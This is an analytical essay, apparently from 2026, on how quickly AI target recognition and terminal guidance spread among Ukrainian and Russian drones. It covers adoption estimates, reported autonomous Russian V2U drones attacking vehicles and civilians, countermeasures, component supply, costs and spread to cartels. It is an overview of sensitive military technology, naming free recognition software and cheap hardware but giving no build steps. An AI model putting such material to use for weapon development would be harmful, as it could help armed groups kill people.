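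It is partly a coincidence that three of the four weapons took 16 months, because the end dates are when somebody published a figure, and the weapons may have reached those numbers earlier. The table also includes only successes, since a drone that never reached mass supply has no end date. Even so, it suggests that a good design takes about a year to a year and a half to reach mass supply, many times longer than a software fix.

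### How many drones have AI guidance

Estimates of how many Ukrainian drones use AI usually start with the country's 2024 order for 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS counted only drones that definitely had AI guidance, and she warned in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* that the true total might be much higher. NORDA said it had sold 10,000 software licences by September 2024, which supports her warning. If those were separate from the government's order, the share was already about 1 per cent.

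Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, but it almost certainly got far less. The Defence Procurement Agency delivered 2.4 million FPV drones that year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine*. By the end of 2025, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules, and X-Drone said it had supplied more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons. Those add up to a little over 3 per cent of the agency's total. The Fourth Law and others were also selling guidance, so the real share was higher, but they would have had to supply more than a million drones or modules to reach half.

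Other accounts at the time suggested that these features were already common. The Kyiv Independent described last-mile targeting as "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, and quoted Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, as saying that virtually all of Ukraine's technological weapons had elements of AI. Syrskyi may have been counting software much simpler than last-mile targeting. And last-mile targeting could be "standard" in the sense that many makers offer it, even if most units still fly cheaper drones without it.

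The best figure for 2026 comes from DroneXL, which reported in July that assembly lines were producing tens of thousands of drones a month with The Fourth Law's modules. Chiu (2026) reports in *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine* that a €90 million German deal provided another 50,000 FPV drones, made by SkyFall with targeting software from the American company Auterion. Two days later, Chiu's *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* added that Germany had confirmed paying for them.

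| Period | AI-guided drones or modules | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,000 (one government order) | Nearly 2 million drones built | 0.5%, a minimum |
| To the end of 2025 | 80,000 (NORDA and X-Drone) | 2.4 million FPV drones delivered in 2025 | 3%, a minimum |
| A month in mid-2026 | 20,000 to 50,000 (The Fourth Law) | 250,000 FPV drones, the monthly output of 2025 | 8 to 20% |

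Including other makers, a reasonable guess for mid-2026 is between 10 and 30 per cent of new FPV drones. The estimate is based mainly on one company's output, and it is too high if Ukraine made many more drones in 2026 than in 2025.

The share is probably much larger among middle-strike drones, which attack roads and depots well behind the front. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that large-scale use of AI targeting began in 2025 for FPV drones and in 2026 for middle-strike drones, of which Ukraine makes tens of thousands a year. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, so most middle-strike drones may already be able to recognise a target.

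Fibre-optic drones limit how far AI guidance can spread. By September 2026 they made up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard was using, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). A crew that flies by cable has little need for software that takes over when the radio link fails. The Khartia Brigade, which tested the Bumblebee, belongs to the National Guard, so even an organisation with some of the best experience of AI guidance now uses mostly fibre-optic drones.

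### What a larger share would do

How much AI guidance can change the war as a whole depends on the share of drones that have it. If guided drones make up a share *s* of all those launched and are *m* times as likely to hit as the others, the fleet scores 1 + *s*(*m* − 1) times as many hits as it would without guidance. Breaking Defense estimated that killing power would easily rise twelvefold if half of Ukraine's drones became three or four times as likely to hit. By this formula, the same number of drones would score 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. To get twelve times as many, Ukraine would also have to launch about five or six times as many drones.

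Recorded hits rose by 143 per cent, from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October, according to defence ministry figures reported in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026). If the guided share of drones had grown from 5 to 20 per cent over those months, and guided drones were four times as likely to hit as other drones, hits would have risen by only 39 per cent. Most of the rise must then have come from something else, such as more launches, better flying weather than in January, or units recording more of their hits to earn points.

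Fedorov said in September that drones account for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes, as Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. This figure is easy to misread in the same way, because it covers every kind of drone, and pilots fly most of them by hand.

### Where "weeks or months" comes from

Writers on the war often say that its innovation cycle lasts weeks or months. CEPA says months, or sometimes weeks, but doesn't explain how it arrived at that. Molloy's estimate of weeks comes from interviews. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French research institute Ifri, that tactical lessons can go out of date within weeks. They give this as a limitation of their own research and did not measure it.

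The same study divides the larger changes in drones at the front into eight phases over about four years, or one every six months. Commercial reconnaissance quadcopters came first, in spring 2022. Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers, and later jammers were small enough for a soldier to carry. FPV drones arrived in early 2023, fibre-optic drones and heavy bomber drones followed in 2024, and AI guidance became important in 2025. The count is partly arbitrary, since another author might merge or split phases, but it is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

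The estimates do not really conflict, because they are for different kinds of change. A pilot can change frequency in an afternoon, and an engineer can revise an interceptor's method of chasing a Shahed in two weeks. A new kind of weapon that forces everyone to fight differently has appeared roughly twice a year.

Ukraine usually looks extraordinarily fast beside peacetime procurement, partly because its weapons have fewer requirements to meet. Skydio's X2, which failed against Russian jammers, followed American requirements from the early 2010s, while Bumblebees were flying with new software a week after the last version. But a peacetime army also has to buy equipment that is safe to store, that soldiers can maintain for decades and that works in wars nobody has foreseen. A Ukrainian FPV drone has to work once, usually within a few months and against one enemy. Comparing similar drones is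 fairer, and it shows a narrower gap. The Pentagon paid to evaluate the second Bumblebee early in 2026 and ordered 8,000 drones from its maker after the August trials. That was quick, although Ukrainian crews had already done much of the testing.

### Does feedback speed things up?

The people who build these weapons mostly credit the constant exchange between soldiers and engineers for the pace of change. The Bumblebee's record fits that explanation, since the drone was used against harder targets after each round of updates. But a well-funded team of good engineers might have improved it without that exchange, and no second team worked on the same drone with the same budget away from the front for comparison.

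The nearest thing to such a comparison comes from Russia. CSIS contrasts the Kronshtadt Group, a drone maker that depended on state contracts, with the engineers and volunteers who built the first Molniya drones in garages. Kronshtadt had been promoting groups of cooperating drones since 2021, including a large combat drone that would direct up to ten small ones. In 2024 it could show only a revised airframe, and by August 2025 industry observers expected the company to go bankrupt. The Molniya's builders worked closely with frontline users. Their drone was in combat by May 2024, and the state then paid to make it in large numbers. Both groups worked in the same war under the same sanctions, so urgency alone can't explain the difference.

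This is good evidence for feedback, but it has two weaknesses. First, a large combat drone that commands others is much harder to build than an aircraft of foam and plywood. Second, CSIS describes the Molniya as one of hundreds of garage projects, most of which never received government money for mass production. Feedback may therefore help mainly by showing quickly which designs deserve that money, rather than by making any particular design improve much faster.

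Free software and cheap hardware would have sped up development even without close contact with soldiers. Some Ukrainian recognition programs build on YOLOv8, a free program that finds objects in images, and the Russian V2U attack drone reportedly uses an earlier version of YOLO. According to Breaking Defense, using such software let Ukrainian companies skip some of the most expensive parts of AI development. Most of the developers that Euromaidan Press asked about used the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer popular with hobbyists and schools.

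Timing helps to separate these causes. Soldiers had been sending developers feedback since 2022, yet in early 2024 terminal guidance still did not work on small, cheap drones, according to Breaking Defense. Reports of Ukrainian drones using it successfully began to multiply that autumn. Feedback alone therefore can't have been enough, and developers probably had to wait for better small computers and software. The arrival of cheap parts explains fairly well why the change came in the mid-2020s. But armies everywhere could buy the same computers and download the same software, and the war explains why Ukraine and Russia were the ones that put them into cheap attack drones in large numbers.

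Money seems to matter most for mass supply. The Institute for the Study of War reported in 2025 that Ukraine was short of investment, computing power and AI specialists. Kostiuk and colleagues found that the government could afford only about a third of what Ukraine's arms industry could produce. German funding covered the shortfall for 50,000 drones, which more feedback would not have done.

### Russia's half of the race

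Russia and Ukraine have both been working seriously on drones that can follow a target by camera since at least mid-2023. Russia's Lancet was an early example, but it was unreliable. Russia's Tyuvik is closer to a Ukrainian drone with target lock, because an operator chooses the target and the drone then attacks without a radio link. Russian experts say the Tyuvik can also navigate by comparing camera images with a stored map, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

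Russia is spreading a simple version of the technology through the Molniya. CSIS reports that every model now in mass production has basic terminal guidance. The software follows a moving object that an operator has marked, without recognising what it is. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300, against about $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

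The V2U is a more ambitious design. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert observed a drone with coloured wings in May 2025, when Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day. This was almost certainly the V2U. At that rate, Russia launched about 3,500 to 4,100 V2U, Molniya-2 and Lancet drones a month in total, equal to a little over 2 per cent of the roughly 167,000 FPV drones it made in an average month of 2025. Although this total leaves out the Tyuvik and any other FPV drones with guidance, AI-guided drones appear to have been a small minority on the Russian side as well.

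CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system", the V2U drone. Examples that Ukrainian specialists examined in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems that could have linked them to an operator. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, but still had a computer able to run recognition software. The missing modem does not prove that the drones chose their own targets, because a drone without a link could simply fly to fixed coordinates. Together with the recognition software and flights in which the drones appeared to search, however, it makes a fairly strong case that they did.

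In one incident that CSIS cites, from May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. But V2Us recovered a month or two later still had modems, so an operator may have been involved. The change to a drone with no link at all came within about four months of those recoveries, a pace as quick as the Bumblebee's early progress.

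*How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026), an opinion article in The Moscow Times, attributes the July 2026 deaths in Zaporizhzhia to a drone that selected its own targets. If CSIS is right about the V2U, that drone was not the first Russian one to do so.

Reports about another Russian drone, the Koshchei, are much less detailed. In October 2026 a sergeant in Ukraine's 25th Airborne Brigade, whose unit had destroyed two of them near Pokrovsk, said that it was very fast and had AI and cameras. The sergeant also mentioned what InternetUA calls means of evasion and Kryzhanivska calls obstacle-avoidance systems. The first suggests that the drone can dodge interceptors and the second that it can avoid things like trees, which are very different abilities. Neither InternetUA nor Kryzhanivska says what the AI does.

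Kryzhanivska also reports that Ukraine expects Russia to fit many of its jet-powered Geran-5 drones with Susanin, a module that navigates at night by matching camera images to a stored map. Ukraine may then have to rethink its street lighting, because lit roads would help the drones navigate. The Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN (2026) point out in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons") that American Tomahawk missiles were matching images of the ground in the 1980s. Cheap cameras and computers have since made the method affordable.

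### Who is ahead

Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises President Zelenskyy, said in September 2026 that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in the use of neural networks in drones. He named the V2U and a new Molniya, and said that Russian systems could recognise a soldier by his weapon and that Ukraine was not yet using such technology on a large scale. RT (2026) reported his remarks in *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* ("Russia has long used such technologies"). RT is a Russian state broadcaster and had good reason to publicise them. Beskrestnov had little reason to flatter Russia, though he may have wanted to alarm his own government into acting.

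Forces News reports that David Hambling, who writes about drones, holds the opposite view. He thinks Ukraine has a clear advantage because it has far more footage for training software, and Russia lacks the storage system to match it.

Both may be right, because they are talking about different things. Ukraine has more data and probably makes more drones that finish an attack on a target somebody has chosen. Russia seems more willing to send out drones that choose for themselves, which is partly a decision about risk, not only a matter of technical ability. Russia also has a record of copying what works and making more of it, as it did with fibre-optic drones. The Institute for the Study of War thought that the Kremlin's efforts to bring volunteer developers under central control might slow them down, which could weaken that advantage.

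Russia depends heavily on foreign electronics for these weapons. CSIS identified 705 components relevant to AI in captured Russian drones and traced more than half to companies headquartered in the United States. American companies made 69 per cent of the memory components and 57 per cent of the processors, while Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of all the components. These figures are based on the brand of each part and don't show who sold it to Russia. Most of the parts are ordinary commercial products that reach many buyers through resellers.

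### How long an advantage lasts

A weapon stops being useful once the enemy can counter it well enough. Russia's jet-powered drones are one of the few cases with dates for both the weapon and the countermeasure.

Russia used five times as many jet-powered drones against Ukraine in July 2026 as in June (Militarnyi, 2026, *Russia Has Quintupled Use of Jet-Powered Drones Against Ukraine*). By mid-August they made up as much as two-thirds of the attack drones in some strikes, though propeller-driven Shaheds remained more numerous overall (Rozouvan, 2026, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*). In late September Ukraine was shooting down 55 per cent of the jet-powered drones (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). By 6 December the figure was 80 per cent, according to Mykhailo Drapatyi, now commander-in-chief (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting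 down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

If every drone that escaped interception reached its target, 45 out of 100 did so in September and 20 out of 100 in December. Russia would have had to launch two and a quarter times as many in December to do the same damage. So within about five months of the large increase, the jets had lost much of their advantage but were far from useless. Drapatyi called even the remaining 20 per cent a "bloody awful situation". The figures for both months come from Ukrainian officials, and the mix of jet models may have changed between September and December.

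Russia appears to be responding with larger numbers of weapons. Zelenskyy said internal Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027.

Countermeasures speed up development, but they also cancel much of the gain. Each new version partly replaces abilities that the enemy has taken away, so a drone with ten updates may be no more effective against current defences than the original was against those of its day. Counting versions therefore exaggerates progress. AI guidance has remained fairly effective against jamming, but less so against guns, nets and disguise, which new software can't always overcome.

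### What holds back mass use

Target recognition is still unreliable, partly because of the cameras. A National Guard programmer with the call sign Jack told Euromaidan Press that whether a drone locks onto a target often depends on how many pixels the target fills. A better camera puts more pixels on a distant truck, but it costs more and is destroyed when the drone explodes. A more powerful computer adds weight and drains the battery, so the drone can't carry as much explosive or fly as far.

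Developers' figures can make target recognition look more accurate than it is. Merlin Hipp of Lancelot Systems showed Euromaidan Press pictures of Russian vehicles with percentages above them and said that the company's software identified targets with over 80 per cent certainty. That percentage may only be the confidence score the program assigns to each label. A program can give a wrong label a score of 90 per cent, so a buyer needs to know how often labels with that score are correct.

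Weather adds to the problem. The Kyiv Independent describes a test on a practice range in western Ukraine in which light rain blurred the camera of a small attack drone and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes before it returned to its target, a civilian car. Over a town, the drone might have mistaken another car for its target.

Cost is harder to judge because contracts differ. The German deal works out at €1,800 (about $2,060) for each SkyFall drone with Auterion's software, more than four times the $448 price of the Vyriy drone with TFL-1. Some of the difference may pay for better cameras, spare parts or training. But a government that can afford only a third of its industry's output has to consider whether one of the more expensive drones would be more useful than four of the cheaper ones.

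Many of the parts come from abroad. Kostiuk and colleagues report that both armies depend on Chinese components, including chips, motors, magnets and batteries. According to CSIS, China has banned sales of important drone and electronic components to Ukraine. A manufacturer that loses a supplier may have to redesign a module that already works, which delays production without improving the weapon.

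Products are also often incompatible. Bondar told Breaking Defense that Ukrainians talk of a "zoo" of technologies, in which one soldier may have ten different software systems on a phone or tablet. Brian Streem of Vermeer said matching the ground to a map was only one of about 36 things that have to work together in his product, including the flight controls and the pressure sensor that measures height. A module that works well in one drone may therefore need weeks of adjustment in the next. Common standards would help, though they might make it harder for small companies to try something new.

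Even a finished product spreads unevenly. The best-organised brigades get new weapons early and report back on them, so developers hear most from the units that least need simpler equipment. Some Merops crews had not installed an available update, so the update speed of a few weeks that engineers often cite made no practical difference to them.

### What other armies are taking from Ukraine

Merops has spread furthest among the weapons in the table. Poland and Romania began deploying it in late 2025, after Russian drones crossed into Polish airspace, and American troops have used it in Kuwait. It suits such countries because it protects people at home and attacks drones, which carry no crew. The US Air Force has become a Vermeer customer.

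*U.S. Orders Additional 1,320 Ukrainian F10 FPV Drones* (Safronov, 2026) reports that the US military ordered another 1,320 F10 attack drones from the Ukrainian company F-Drones in October 2026. It does not mention AI, so the order is not evidence that the US is adopting AI guidance. Production has also begun to move abroad. Auterion and the Ukrainian company Airlogix have started making more than 5,000 long-range attack drones in Germany, according to Militarnyi's *German Auterion and Ukrainian Airlogix Begin Production of 5,000+ Drones for Ukraine* (2026). Although the drones are for Ukraine, Germany gains a factory and workers who know the product.

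Kostiuk and colleagues advise NATO countries to build factories that can expand quickly and to train operators and engineers early, since training can't be hurried once a war starts. They also want armies to give soldiers a safe place to experiment. If tactical lessons really go out of date within weeks, buying a large stock of finished drones is risky, and an army would do better to buy fewer, with a contract for regular updates.

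The study finds that AI software has been most useful in Ukraine for speeding up analysis and helping pilots, and that small teams of people and machines work better than autonomous swarms. Elsewhere it predicts that superiority will go to whoever first uses AI on a mass scale, including for automated decisions. This prediction seems to conflict with the finding, which describes what has worked so far and has much better evidence behind it. The study also warns against treating small drones as a replacement for air power. Ukraine and Russia rely on them partly because neither controls the sky, while NATO expects to control it.

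### Armed groups

Criminal and rebel groups can also copy some of this. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite counts of drone attacks by Mexican cartels. There were only five in 2020, but 107 the following year and 233 the year after that. The first six months of 2023 alone brought 260. In July 2025, news reports said Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating whether people linked to Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones.

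Ukraine can't have caused the earlier growth in that way, since the attacks multiplied years before those reports and before AI guidance worked on cheap drones. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones so far. Groups that attack villages or police stations that have few jammers also need target lock less than a Ukrainian brigade does.

Makers have taken some precautions against copying. The Fourth Law's module is locked to Ukrainian systems, so a captured one will not work on a Russian drone, according to RBC-Ukraine. But neither this lock nor encryption stops a capable programmer from starting with the same free software that Ukrainian companies used.

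The greater danger may be that automation makes experience less important. A group that wants good FPV pilots has to find people who have flown in a war, or train its own over weeks. Soldiers can learn to use Ukraine's automated functions in anywhere from half an hour to a day. If similar products reach the open market, a group will no longer need to send anyone to Ukraine to learn.
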